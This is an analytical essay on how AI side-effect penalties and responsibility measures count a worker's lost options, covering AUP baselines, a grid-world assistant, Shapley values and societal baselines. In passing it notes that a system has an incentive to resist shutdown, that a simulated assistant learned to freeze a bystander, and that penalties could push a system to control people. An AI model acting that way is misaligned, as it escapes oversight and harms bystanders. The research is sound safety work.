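The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, the baseline already includes its breaking. Researchers deal with this by predicting two futures, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start.

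Even this isn't enough in an example from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. An agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted damage when it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the open door, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues therefore recommend returning to the inaction baseline, which gives the agent a reason to close the door, and using the task reward to discourage harmful offsetting. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna said that she no longer thought the stepwise baseline was a good idea. But Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, consider the problem of offsetting unsolved,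 partly because a system that keeps earning reward for a finished task has a reason to resist being switched off.

### Versions A and C

With the worker's values in the formula, the three baselines give these results:

| Baseline | Version A: the firm's system closes six occupations | Version C: demand shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.75 for as long as they stay closed | 0.75 for as long as they stay closed |
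| Inaction | 0.75 for as long as they stay closed | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0.75 once, then 0 | 0 |

All three baselines register version A, but they give the system different incentives afterwards. Suppose that keeping the occupations closed saves the firm 0.01 per step, which is worth 1 in total if γ = 0.99. With λ = 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the stepwise baseline penalizes the system by about 0.5 once, so closing them still yields a net gain. The inaction baseline applies a penalty of 0.5 at every step until they reopen, which makes closing them a net loss. In this case, the worker needs the system to offset its earlier action by reopening the occupations. If we kept AUP's absolute differences with the stepwise baseline, reopening all six would incur another penalty of 0.5.

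In version C, both inaction baselines give zero. No system acts, so the two terms in each difference are the same expression and cancel. Even if some system in the town is busy with other work, demand shifts in the same way with and without it, so the worker's values after the shift are equal in both terms. The result would still be zero if she had lost all eight occupations. If the penalty used the system's own values instead, a busy system might have a positive penalty, but only because of what it had done to its own options.

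In the AXRP interview, Krakovna explains that any difference from the world where the agent does nothing counts as caused by the agent. This makes "caused by" precise, but the test works less well when several systems produce a loss together, as in version B.

Only comparison with the starting state gives a positive penalty for version C. But this penalizes the system for something it didn't do, and the system could reduce the penalty by stopping customers from changing what they buy, which would be the sushi problem on the scale of a town. One of the formulas in *Be Considerate* combines other agents' values with the starting state, so it could register a loss like the one in version C. In that model, however, the other agents act only after the first agent has finished, so the first agent has few chances to interfere with them.

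### When chance decides

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues also formally define interference. An agent has an *interference incentive* if some other policy would score higher than the baseline policy when the agent gets only the auxiliary reward for keeping future tasks possible. They prove that their method avoids such incentives in deterministic environments, where it is equivalent to relative reachability.

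This is harder when the environment involves chance. Suppose there is a 10 per cent probability that someone will walk into a room and knock over a vase. The agent shouldn't get in the way if they do, and it shouldn't break the vase itself if they don't. Averaging over both possibilities doesn't distinguish these cases. An appendix therefore suggests making the definition depend on the environment's *random seed*, the number from which a simulation generates all its chance events. The same chance events happen in any two runs with the same seed, so the person comes in during both or neither. The agent has an interference incentive if, for that seed, the baseline policy isn't the best one for the auxiliary reward.

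In version C, suppose demand had an even chance of shifting, and it did. If we compare what happened with the average of what could have happened, each of the six closed occupations had a baseline value of 0.5 to the worker and now has a value of 0. A system that did nothing would then have a score of 6 × 0.5 / 8 = 0.375. If we instead use the same random seed for the actual outcome and the baseline, demand shifts in both and the score is zero. Using the same seed is meant to avoid penalizing the system for bad luck, and it does, but it also removes the last sign of the worker's loss from the score.

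Nobody can rerun a real town with the same seed, and Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to apply the idea outside simulations. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead, an idea they take from Armstrong and Levinstein. This means calculating how likely each outcome is given what the agent did, and how likely it would be if the agent had done nothing, averaging over outside disturbances in both cases. Lindner and colleagues have in mind chaotic systems, where even a harmless action changes the details of everything that follows, including the weather, so comparing two particular histories would penalise almost any action. This method also gives zero for version C, since the system does not change the probability that demand will shift.

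### The case for ignoring other causes

Designers of these penalties can reply that none of this is a fault, because a penalty is meant to give one system an incentive, not to measure the state of society. Krakovna and colleagues write in the 2020 paper that the baseline represents what happens by default, which may be neither safe nor good. Bad outcomes can follow from it, but if the agent didn't cause them, they aren't side effects of its actions. A commenter on Krakovna's post asked whether an impact measure should distinguish inaction that kills someone from inaction that doesn't. Krakovna replied that if a system is never deployed and someone dies, the system isn't responsible for the death.

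The practical argument for this position is stronger than the one about responsibility. People close off options all the time, by eating the sushi, taking one job instead of another, or no longer buying what their neighbours make. A system penalized for every such loss would have a motive to control anyone who might cause one, and a more capable system would be better at controlling them. To protect the worker in version C, it might have to override the customers' choices, and so take options away from them.

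Lukes holds officials responsible for harm they could have prevented, so he would probably expect a capable system to do more than avoid making things worse. But a designer could accept that duty without including it in the penalty. Krakovna describes the task reward as specifying what the system should do and the penalty as specifying what it shouldn't, so helping workers whose occupations are disappearing could be part of the task.

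Researchers still use the method to steer single systems. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps AUP's sum of absolute differences from a cautious baseline action. It replaces the agent's own values with scores from outside overseers, to let weaker overseers restrain a stronger agent.

### What a score of zero leaves open

The defence works as long as nobody uses the penalty for anything else. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether people are keeping their options, and asks every company what penalties its AI systems have incurred. The companies use workers' values and an inaction baseline, as a careful critic would want. In version C, they all truthfully report zero even though the worker has lost six of her eight occupations. They could also truthfully report zero if she still had all eight or had none left.

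The regulator also couldn't assume that the reports from different companies would add up to the total loss. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar surveyed the field in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) and found that existing work had studied the side effects of a single agent's actions. They listed settings with several agents as an open problem.

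Outside changes can also make a system's own harmful actions look small. Suppose the six occupations will close in a year whatever anyone does, and a system closes them now. If each step is a year and γ = 0.95, the year of access that the worker loses is worth 0.05 for each of the six goals. The system's score is 6 × 0.05 / 8 = 0.0375, compared with 0.75 if the occupations had otherwise stayed open. This score fairly describes the difference the system made, but it also means that even deliberate closures will have low scores where people's options are disappearing quickly.

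The problem is worse when people depend on the system. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car along a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so it receives no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. Lindner and colleagues add that even the inaction baseline is unsafe if the agent has taken over the wheel from a human, since the car was already moving when the agent started.

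The same could happen with hiring if firms gradually handed recruitment for all eight occupations to one system and dismissed the people who used to do it. If the system then did nothing, the worker couldn't enter any occupation, so her baseline would be zero. The system could stop recruiting for six of the eight without any penalty for reducing her options, because two is more than none. AUP would even favour closing those six, because it penalises absolute differences from the baseline. The average difference per goal is 1 if the system recruits for all eight and 0.25 if it recruits for only two.

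As people come to depend on AI systems for more of what they do, the consequences of a system doing nothing get worse, so comparing its actions with inaction becomes a less demanding test of how it treats them. The regulator would learn more from the average value of the worker's eight goals after the system has acted, which falls from 1 to 0.25 in both versions A and C. The companies must already have estimated this average to calculate the penalty.

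## Why one-at-a-time comparisons miss a loss caused by many systems

Even if the regulator persuades every company to use workers' values and a sensible baseline, the companies' reports could add up to zero when a worker has lost most of her options, or to several times what she lost. This is because each comparison changes one system's behaviour while holding everyone else's fixed. This method works well when one system is responsible for a loss but badly when many are.

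### One assistant and one bystander

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025; later retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*) gives the strongest demonstration that an AI system can disempower someone it has no reason to harm. The simulation places two people and an AI assistant on a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The assistant learns to help one person, the user. The other is a bystander with her own goal, and neither person's reward depends on the other's.

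To measure the bystander's loss, they add up her empowerment over a run, giving less weight to later steps. If J_B(π) is this total when the assistant follows policy π, her loss is

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A),$$

where π_A is the policy the assistant has learned and π_ref is a reference policy. In the experiments, the reference assistant acts at random. Empowerment takes a lot of computation, so they estimate it from how much the bystander's next move affects her position three steps later if everyone otherwise moves at random.

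They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of capability, and trained assistants with two different objectives. The bystander lost empowerment in these shares of the layouts:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers and pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
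| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The last row has the most striking difference. Yang and colleagues suspect that the bystander's movements act as noise for an assistant pursuing the user's goal, and that freezing the bystander for three steps at a time removes that noise. The estimate of the user's empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so an assistant that maximises it has less to gain from freezing her. Both kinds of assistant faced the same layouts, so the difference must come from their policies. The rates may not carry over to homes or hospitals, because the program that generated the layouts always put boxes next to the user.

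The measured loss also depends on using a random assistant as the reference. In one layout that Yang and colleagues examined, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the assistant leaves the box there because moving it wouldn't help the user. A comparison with inaction would give a loss of zero. A random assistant presumably moves the box now and then, so the bystander has a loss relative to that reference.

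A natural remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this on 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. When the assistant maximised the sum instead, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user collected significantly less reward. With more bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them could do.

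The definition works well for losses that build up slowly. Suppose the assistant chooses actions that help the user at the bystander's expense more often than the reference assistant does, by a discounted total of η over a run. Suppose each of these actions causes her a loss of at least δ, and everything else the assistant does gives her back at most ε. Yang and colleagues prove that her loss is then at least ηδ − ε. Many small harms can therefore add up to a large measured loss, provided that the same assistant does them all. The two terms in D_B differ only in the policy of one designated assistant. If ten assistants shared a building, an analyst would have to apply the formula ten times, each time holding the other nine fixed.

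### Ten firms, none of which made the difference

In version B, six of the worker's occupations close once at least six of the ten firms have automated their hiring. If n firms automate, the worker's loss of empowerment is

$$L(n)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } n\le 5,\\ 2 \text{ bits} & \text{if } n\ge 6.\end{cases}$$

All ten firms automate, so she loses 2 bits. The effect of any one firm's action is L(10) − L(9) = 0, so the ten single effects add up to 0. But if no firm had automated, she would have lost nothing, so their joint effect is L(10) − L(0) = 2 bits.

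This is *overdetermination*, in which each of several causes is dispensable because the others are enough to produce the effect. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the example of a forest fire where lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have been enough. Neither is a *but-for cause*, which *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes as an agent that could have changed the outcome just by acting differently.

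The opposite error occurs if exactly six firms automate. Without any one of them, the loss would be 2 bits smaller, because L(6) − L(5) = 2. The six single effects therefore add up to 12 bits, although the worker had only 3 bits to begin with. This total rises from 0 to 12 bits when the sixth firm automates and returns to 0 when the seventh does. A regulator who collected reports once a year would miss the high total if the number of automated firms went from five to eight between two reports.

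Adding up single effects gives the right total when each effect is independent of the others. If each firm's automation took 0.2 bits from the worker regardless of what the other firms did, the ten effects would add up to exactly 2 bits. The method fails when the effect of one system depends on how many others have done the same thing. That seems common in the losses that Kulveit and colleagues describe. For example, a government that depends on taxes from workers can do without the taxes of some workers, but not of most.

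Asking what a firm could have expected before it acted does not help much either. Suppose a firm thinks that each of the other nine has an even chance of automating, independently of the rest. Its decision matters only if exactly five of them automate, which has a probability of about 0.25, so the expected effect of automating is 0.49 bits. If it thinks instead that each has a 90 per cent chance, the expected effect is about 0.015 bits. A firm's decision therefore seems to matter less when the firm is more certain that the worker will lose her options anyway.

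*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes a lake with 100 fishermen, where all the fish will die if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so he does too. A definition that considers one fisherman at a time gives each of them almost no blame, although together they destroyed the fishery.

This also affects incentives. Suppose automation is worth 0.5 to each firm, and each firm's system gets a penalty equal to the bits the worker loses compared with what would happen if that firm held back and the others acted the same. If all ten automate, none has a reason to stop, because it would give up 0.5 without reducing its penalty. If only five automate, a sixth would gain 0.5 but incur a penalty of 2, so it has a reason to hold back. Both situations are Nash equilibria, and which one the firms end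 up in depends on what they expect of one another.

### When the firms act in turn

In practice, the firms would probably automate at different times. Suppose one firm automates at each step and we use the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each firm's latest action with doing nothing. The results then depend heavily on what we predict the other firms will do afterwards.

If we assume that everyone else will stop, the first five firms have no effect, because five aren't enough to close the occupations. We then attribute all 2 bits of the loss to the sixth firm and none to the last four, even though the sixth did exactly what the first five had done.

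If we correctly assume that the other firms will go on, the sixth firm could delay the closure by only one step by holding back for good, because the next firm would take its place. To compare this delay with a permanent loss, we can weight the loss t steps from now by (1 − γ)γ^t, with γ = 0.99. Losing 2 bits forever then counts as 2, while losing them for one step, which is the sixth firm's effect, counts as 0.02. Each earlier firm could also have delayed the closure by a step, but the effects of all these firms add up to only about 0.12. Steinbeck's tractor driver similarly reasons that someone else would take his place.

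The version in which everyone else stops works fairly well as an incentive. The first five firms could automate without a penalty, but the sixth and every firm after it would hold back if the penalty was large enough. The worker would keep her options, although whoever automates first would be rewarded. But this works only if each system predicts that the others will stop, and a system that is good at predicting its competitors would predict that they won't.

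### Changing several actions at once

The obvious fix is a *joint counterfactual*, a comparison that changes the actions of several systems together. For the firms, the simplest joint counterfactual replaces all ten decisions and gives the correct answer, 2 bits.

However, someone has to choose the group. In version B, any five firms could have kept the occupations open by holding back together, and there are 252 ways to pick five firms out of ten. Each group of five has a joint effect of 2 bits, while any group of four has no effect. If we divide the ten firms into two groups of five, their effects add up to 4 bits, so the same double counting occurs for groups. Comparing with a world in which none of the firms automated avoids both problems and is a sensible way to ask what automation did to the worker, but it doesn't measure what any firm or smaller group contributed.

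It may also be unrealistic to imagine the firms changing course together. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore include the cost of coordinating. If δ is how much less likely the outcome would have been under some alternative that a group could have brought about, c is the extra cost of bringing it about, and N is a number that sets how much cost matters, then the group's blame relative to that alternative is

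$$\delta\,\frac{N-c}{N}.$$

The group's overall blame is the highest of its blame values across the feasible alternatives. If the firms could have agreed that five of them would keep hiring in the old way, at a cost of 20 when N is 100, their overall blame would be at least 0.8. If no agreement was possible, perhaps because they didn't know of one another's plans, it would be zero.

In one of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a committee of seven rejects a good bill because five members vote against it. Members can also pressure one another, which has a downside but makes everyone more likely to vote for the bill. Under one set of beliefs about how well this works, a member who voted against the bill has a blame of 0.073, and a member who voted for it still has 0.022 because she could have joined in pressuring the others. By the same reasoning, a firm that never automated could share some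 blame for not helping to organise the other firms.

This is a reasonable account of blame, but it can't be used to measure loss. The worker has lost 2 bits whether or not the firms could have coordinated. If competition makes agreements impossible, as it often does in accounts of gradual disempowerment, the blame can fall to zero while the loss stays the same.

### Dividing two bits among ten firms

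Once we have the joint effect, we can try to divide it, usually with the *Shapley value*. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to assess a player's prospects in a game (Hart, *Shapley Value*, 2008). According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), it was originally meant to divide fairly a financial surplus that several producers had produced together, but researchers now also use it to divide responsibility.

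Let v(S) be the worker's loss if only the firms in group S automate, and let n be the number of firms. Firm i's share is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

Here N is the set of all the firms. A firm's share is how much the loss grows when that firm automates, averaged over all possible orders in which the firms could automate one after another. In version B, the loss always appears when the sixth firm automates. Each firm is sixth in a tenth of the orders, so each gets a share of 0.2 bits. Unlike the stepwise baseline, this share doesn't depend on which firm was actually sixth.

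The shares add up to 2 bits, as they should. If only six firms automate, each of the six has a share of 0.33 bits and the other four have none, and the total is still 2 bits. Friedenberg and Halpern cite a proof by the economist H. Peyton Young that no other method meets all three of these conditions: the shares add up to the total, renaming the agents changes nothing, and if an agent contributes at least as much to every group in one situation as in another, its share in the first is at least as large.

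Someone could reject the condition that the shares add up to the total. Friedenberg and Halpern mention the philosopher D. E. Cooper's comparison of collective responsibility to a stew. The stew tastes good because of how the ingredients combine, and it would be odd to say that the carrots are responsible for a tenth of the flavour. The ten firms' shares are a bit like this. Each firm's share is 0.2 bits, but no firm or group of firms could have given the worker back any amount between 0 and 2 bits by acting differently. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* describes responsibility scores as useful for ranking causes, even though a score may have no meaning as a quantity. Ranking doesn't help here, because the ten firms are identical and would all have the same score.

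The law sometimes postpones the division. Under *joint and several liability*, an injured person can recover the full damages from any one of the parties responsible, and that party then has to seek contributions from the others. For the worker, a right to 2 bits' worth of compensation from any one of the ten firms would be more useful than a right to a tenth of it from each. The firms would still have to settle their shares among themselves, and a Shapley value could help them do so.

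### Who counts as a party

Suppose now that the occupations close only if at least six of the ten firms automate and demand for what those occupations produce also shifts. Both happen, and the worker loses 2 bits. To find out how much of the loss comes from circumstances, we can treat the shift in demand as an eleventh party.

In a random order of the eleven, the shift completes the loss if at least six firms come before it, so it must be in one of the last five positions. Its share is therefore 5/11 of the loss, or 0.91 bits. The firms split the remaining 1.09 bits equally, at 0.11 each. This seems to divide the loss between agents and circumstances, as we wanted.

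But if we treat the firms as a single bloc, there are only two parties, the shift and the bloc, and the loss requires both. Each then gets 1 bit, even though we have changed only how we group the firms.

Game theorists have several ways to handle blocs. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) describes a model by Guillermo Owen in which blocs bargain with each other first, and then members bargain within each bloc. If we divide the loss in the same two stages, the firms as a bloc get 1 bit, and each firm gets 0.1 bits. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) compares two values for a group. The first merges the group into one player and gives the firms 1 bit. The second averages the effect of removing whichever of the group's members are present, and gives the firms 0.91 bits. Adding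 up the firms' individual shares gives 1.09 bits. All of these methods need someone to specify the blocs beforehand.

The differences can be much larger. Suppose that in the original version B, without the shift in demand, five of the ten firms use a hiring system from the same supplier. Counted separately, those five have a combined share of 1 bit. If we count the supplier as one party in their place, its share is 1.67 bits, and the other five firms have 0.07 each. If it supplies six firms, its share is all 2 bits and the other four firms have none. Counting the supplier as one party seems fair if it can decide for all its customers, for instance by changing the software they share, but unfair if each firm chose the system freely and could have switched it off. Pettit's test of whether a group is organised enough to act as an agent might help here, but no formula for dividing losses includes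 it.

We can also subdivide circumstances. If the loss required both domestic and export demand to shift, listing these as two parties would lower the firms' combined share from 1.09 bits to 0.64. A firm could make itself look even less responsible by listing more conditions that the loss depended on, such as a working electricity grid.

Halpern's answer to the electricity grid is to treat it as a background condition because it is so normal, as we usually do with the oxygen a fire needs. Causes tend to be somewhat abnormal, and Halpern suggests that what counts as normal depends on how often something happens, on moral judgements, and on conventions such as legal standards. This works for oxygen but is risky for slow social change, because automation becomes normal as more firms adopt it. By the time the tenth firm automates, an analyst who relies on frequency could treat automated hiring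 as part of the background and blame the loss on whatever was still unusual, perhaps the worker's choice of career.

Mu and Najib (2026) take a different approach in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. They divide among the agents only the part of the loss that the agents could have prevented by acting together. For example, two self-driving cars approach an icy junction and neither brakes, so a crash is certain. If both had braked, the first would have failed to stop with a probability of 0.2 and the second with a probability of 0.6, leaving a 0.12 chance of a crash. The Shapley value divides the other 0.88, assigning 0.64 to the first car and 0.24 to the second because the first was better able to stop. Nobody is responsible for the remaining 0.12.

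Adapted to bits, this method assigns 0.2 bits to each firm and none to the shift in demand, because the firms could have prevented the whole loss despite the shift. In version C they could have prevented none of it, so all 2 bits remain unassigned. This describes version C accurately, and a regulator could add up such remainders across many losses. But the result depends on which agents we include and what we think they could have done. For example, if we counted the customers as agents, they could have prevented the loss in version C by buying what they used to buy.

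### Counting how far each firm was from mattering

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, don't divide anything. They ask how much would have to change before an agent's action made the difference. If N is the smallest number of other changes needed, the agent's *degree of responsibility* is

$$\frac{1}{N+1}.$$

Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote is critical, so each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before any one vote became critical, so the degree is 1/6. The ten firms are in almost the same position. Four of them would have to hold back before any other firm's decision mattered, so each has a degree of 1/5.

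| Firms that automate | Effect of removing one firm (bits) | Total of these effects (bits) | Shapley share per firm (bits) | Degree of responsibility per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 1/5 |

The last two figures in the bottom row match only by coincidence. The 0.2 bits is a tenth of the loss, while degrees of responsibility needn't add up to any fixed total. The ten firms' degrees add up to 2 and the six firms' to 6.

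An advantage of this measure is that adding circumstances to the list of parties doesn't dilute the firms' responsibility. If the loss also needs demand to shift, each firm still has a degree of 1/5. The shift has a degree of 1, because the loss wouldn't have happened without it. A party's degree can still depend on what another party was able to do. In one of Halpern's examples, one voter controls eight votes and another controls three. If the first voter must cast all eight together, the second has no responsibility for the result. If the first can split them, the second has a degree of 1/2.

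Halpern calls the definition naive and suggests alternatives, such as halving the degree for every change needed, which would give each of the ten firms 1/16. There is some evidence that people's judgments of responsibility roughly match the definition, but later experiments suggest that people also consider how many ways there are to reach a situation where the person's action matters. With thousands of firms, both the original definition and the halving version would give each firm a tiny score in most cases.

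The definition can also take the order of events into account. Chockler and Halpern discuss Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first, and Billy's would have smashed the bottle a moment later. In a model that includes whose rock hit the bottle, only Suzy's throw is a cause. If the ten firms automate in turn, the last four are like Billy. They automate after the occupations have closed, so their degree of responsibility is 0. For each of the first six, the degree is 1 if we can imagine the last four automating without closing anything, and 1/5 if we can't.

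Chockler and Halpern define *blame* as an agent's expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed or ought to have believed. Suppose a firm thought it equally likely that four, six or ten firms, including itself, would automate. Its degree of responsibility would be 0, 1 or 1/5 respectively, so its blame is 0.4. An advantage over measuring the effect of removing one firm is that a firm certain that all ten will automate still has blame of 1/5, rather than zero.

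### Following one action through a system

A loss can also involve many agents because they respond to one another. A single decision might lead other people and systems to act differently, and their actions then cause some of the harm. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) try to separate the part of an action's effect that comes through later decisions from the part that comes through changes in the state of the world.

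In Triantafyllou and colleagues' main example, a simulated patient has sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. At each step, an AI system recommends a treatment and a clinician accepts or overrides it. The treatment fails. They estimate that it would have had an 82 per cent chance of success if, at step 10, the clinician had overridden the AI and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation.

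To divide this effect, they compare three courses of events:

1. What actually happened, in which the treatment fails.
2. A mixed case, in which the clinician's action at step 10 stays as it was, but everyone afterwards acts as they would have done if it had been different. The chance of success is about 0.374.
3. The full alternative, in which the action at step 10 is different and everything follows from that. The chance of success is 0.82.

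The step from the first case to the second measures the effect that passes through the agents' later actions, which is 45.6 per cent of the total. The step from the second to the third measures the remaining 54.4 per cent, which passes through the patient's state. The order of the steps matters because, in another of the experiments, the two parts didn't add up to the total when the second part was measured by changing the action at step 10 and keeping everyone's later actions as they were.

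Triantafyllou and colleagues then use the Shapley value to divide the first part between the clinician's later decisions and the AI's. They suggest that a clinician who couldn't have predicted the AI's responses should bear only 73.5 per cent of the blame for the decision, because the AI's responses account for the other 26.5 per cent. They needed the Shapley value because the separate effects through each agent don't add up to their combined effect. In a larger test with 8,728 alternative actions, the sum differed from the combined effect by up to 95 per cent.

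They also varied how much the clinician trusted the AI. As trust increased, less of the effect passed through the clinician's decisions, and with complete trust none of it did. Kulveit and colleagues fear a similar change on a larger scale, and here an analyst can measure it. However, the method can understate the influence of a system that works only through others. In a second environment, a language model gives instructions to two simulated robots. When one robot picks up a different object, the model tells it to deliver the object somewhere else, yet the model's share of the effect is zero because only the robots can change the environment directly. An AI adviser whose instructions everyone followed could also have a share of zero.

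These results depend on strong assumptions about chance. Different causal models can fit the same data equally well but give different answers about what would have happened otherwise. To choose between them, Triantafyllou and colleagues assume, among other things, that the random influences on different events are independent. They acknowledge that real settings often violate such assumptions.

The 54.4 per cent is the share of the effect of the clinician's decision that came about through the patient's body, not the share of the harm that circumstances caused. The calculation starts from one action by one agent. In version B, changing any one firm's decision has no effect on the worker, so there is no effect to divide, and in version C there is no action to start from.

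## Baselines that name no culprit

In version C, no single system's action or inaction changes the worker's options, and in version B no single firm's decision does either. To count both losses, an analyst has to compare the worker's options with something other than what they would have been if one system had done nothing. Across a whole society, there may be no suitable system to pick anyway. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no central authority or explicit objectives, and that it can lose control through many small, often rational decisions to delegate.

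Political philosophers have had a similar debate about world poverty. Thomas Pogge argues in *Baselines for Determining Harm* that citizens of rich countries harm the global poor by upholding unjust international rules, which raises the question of what baseline to use when judging that the poor are worse off. Patten's *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?* distinguishes comparisons with the past from comparisons with what would have happened without the alleged cause.

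Four baselines seem worth testing on the worker: an earlier state, a world without any of the AI systems, a fixed minimum of options, and the best arrangement people could feasibly bring about. The tests use her empowerment, which falls from 3 bits to 1.

### An earlier state

Comparing the worker's current options with the ones she used to have gives a loss of 2 bits in all three versions. The analyst needs only a record of what the worker could do then and what she can do now, both scored with the same model.

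The comparison also includes changes that hardly anyone would call disempowerment. A dancer can do fewer kinds of work at 60 than at 20. A student who becomes a surgeon gives up several other careers, probably gladly. If a river silts up, the people who fished there lose an occupation.

Comparing groups instead of individuals removes some of these effects. If we compare 40-year-olds today with people who were 40 a generation ago, the effects of ageing largely cancel. If we measure school-leavers' options before they choose a career, the options they later give up willingly don't count as losses. Neither comparison removes the effects of natural change. Comparing groups also covers people who started work after the six occupations closed, even though they have lost nothing relative to their own past.

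The result of a historical comparison depends on the starting date and on what the analyst counts. Pogge's opponent Mathias Risse prefers a historical benchmark and argues that the last few centuries have greatly improved human well-being. Pogge replies that the number of people living on less than $2 a day rose slightly, from 2,497 million in 1987 to 2,505 million in 2004, although their share of the world's population fell from 50 to 39 per cent. He also thinks that such trends don't answer the complaint. If the proportion of people in slavery in the United States of 1845 had been falling, and their food and treatment improving, a comparison with an earlier state would have shown a gain. But the people still enslaved would have had almost no options, and their claim to freedom would have been just as strong.

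### A world without the AI systems

The analyst could instead compare the actual world with one that has no AI systems. This extends the joint counterfactual for the ten firms to the whole economy, so the analyst does not have to choose which group of firms to vary. If human recruiters would have kept the six occupations open, the loss is 2 bits in versions A and B. It is zero in version C, where demand would have shifted anyway. Losses from ageing and natural change also cancel, because they occur in both worlds. An option that someone gives up willingly still counts as a loss if AI was the reason, as when a translator lets a language lapse because she is happy to leave that work to a machine.

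It is hard to describe the world used for comparison. Patten raises this problem for the claim that the World Trade Organization causes poverty. Without the organization, countries might not trade, might trade under the agreement that preceded it, or might do something else. In version B, human recruiters or older software with fixed rules might replace the ten AI systems. If the older software would have closed the same six occupations, the loss measured against it is zero.

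The result also depends on whether the baseline is a world where the systems never existed or one where they disappear today. Once firms depend on the systems to recruit, switching them all off would leave the worker with nothing, so AI would appear to have given her 1 bit. The relevant comparison is a world in which nobody ever built them, where she would have 3 bits, but that world becomes harder to describe the longer people use AI. Risse dismisses comparisons with a history without European conquest as too speculative, because there are no knowable facts to base them on. The same objection would apply to a comparison with several decades without AI. A comparison over two or three years, or between regions that adopted AI at different times, seems more manageable.

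### A fixed minimum

The baseline can also be the minimum number of options that is enough, whatever the worker had before. If the minimum is four occupations, or 2 bits, she is 1 bit short in all three versions. If it is two, she isn't short.

Pogge uses a minimum of this kind, requiring institutions to fulfil human rights as far as is reasonably possible. One advantage is that a minimum doesn't depend on history. Pogge imagines a world as unequal as ours whose inhabitants have only just come into existence. They have no past to compare themselves with, but we can still tell that some of them lack basic necessities.

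A shortfall is not the same as a loss. Someone who never had more than two options is as far below the minimum as the worker, and so is someone who gave up all but two to enter a monastery. A minimum also doesn't measure changes above it, so the worker could go from eight occupations to four without affecting the result. Patten makes a related criticism of Pogge, that a threshold standard leaves out the claims of people above the threshold.

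A minimum defined by jobs or income would be a seriously flawed measure of gradual disempowerment, since people might stay rich enough to remain above it while they lose influence. The minimum would have to include some say over institutions, perhaps as a required level of human participation in decisions. The analyst doesn't need to compare the actual world with any other, but people have to agree on how much is enough.

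### The best arrangement people could bring about

In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (1969), Johan Galtung defines violence as whatever causes a gap between what people's lives could be and what they are. By this definition, a death from tuberculosis today is violence because medicine could have prevented it, but a death from it in the eighteenth century was not, because it was probably unavoidable. Galtung calls violence structural when no identifiable person is acting.

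This stretches the word "violence", but the comparison behind it is useful. Let M be the set of arrangements that people could feasibly bring about, and let O(m) be the worker's empowerment under arrangement m. Her shortfall is

$$\max_{m\in M} O(m) - O(\text{actual}).$$

Suppose a law could keep entry open in version A, and public funding for the training college could do so in version B. The shortfall is then 2 bits in each. In version C, suppose retraining and new export markets could reopen three of the six occupations, but nothing could reopen the other three. The best feasible arrangement gives her five occupations, or 2.32 bits, so her shortfall is 1.32 bits, and the other 0.68 bits of her loss don't count toward it.

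| Baseline | A | B | C | What the analyst needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier state | 2 | 2 | 2 | What options she had before |
| No AI systems | 2 | 2 | 0 | What would have existed instead |
| Minimum of 2 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | How much is enough |
| Best feasible arrangement | 2 | 2 | 1.32 | Which reforms would work |

With this baseline, options lost to ageing or natural change count only if people could do something about the loss, so an operable cataract counts but an incurable condition doesn't. An option that someone gave up willingly also counts if a feasible reform, such as free retraining, would restore it.

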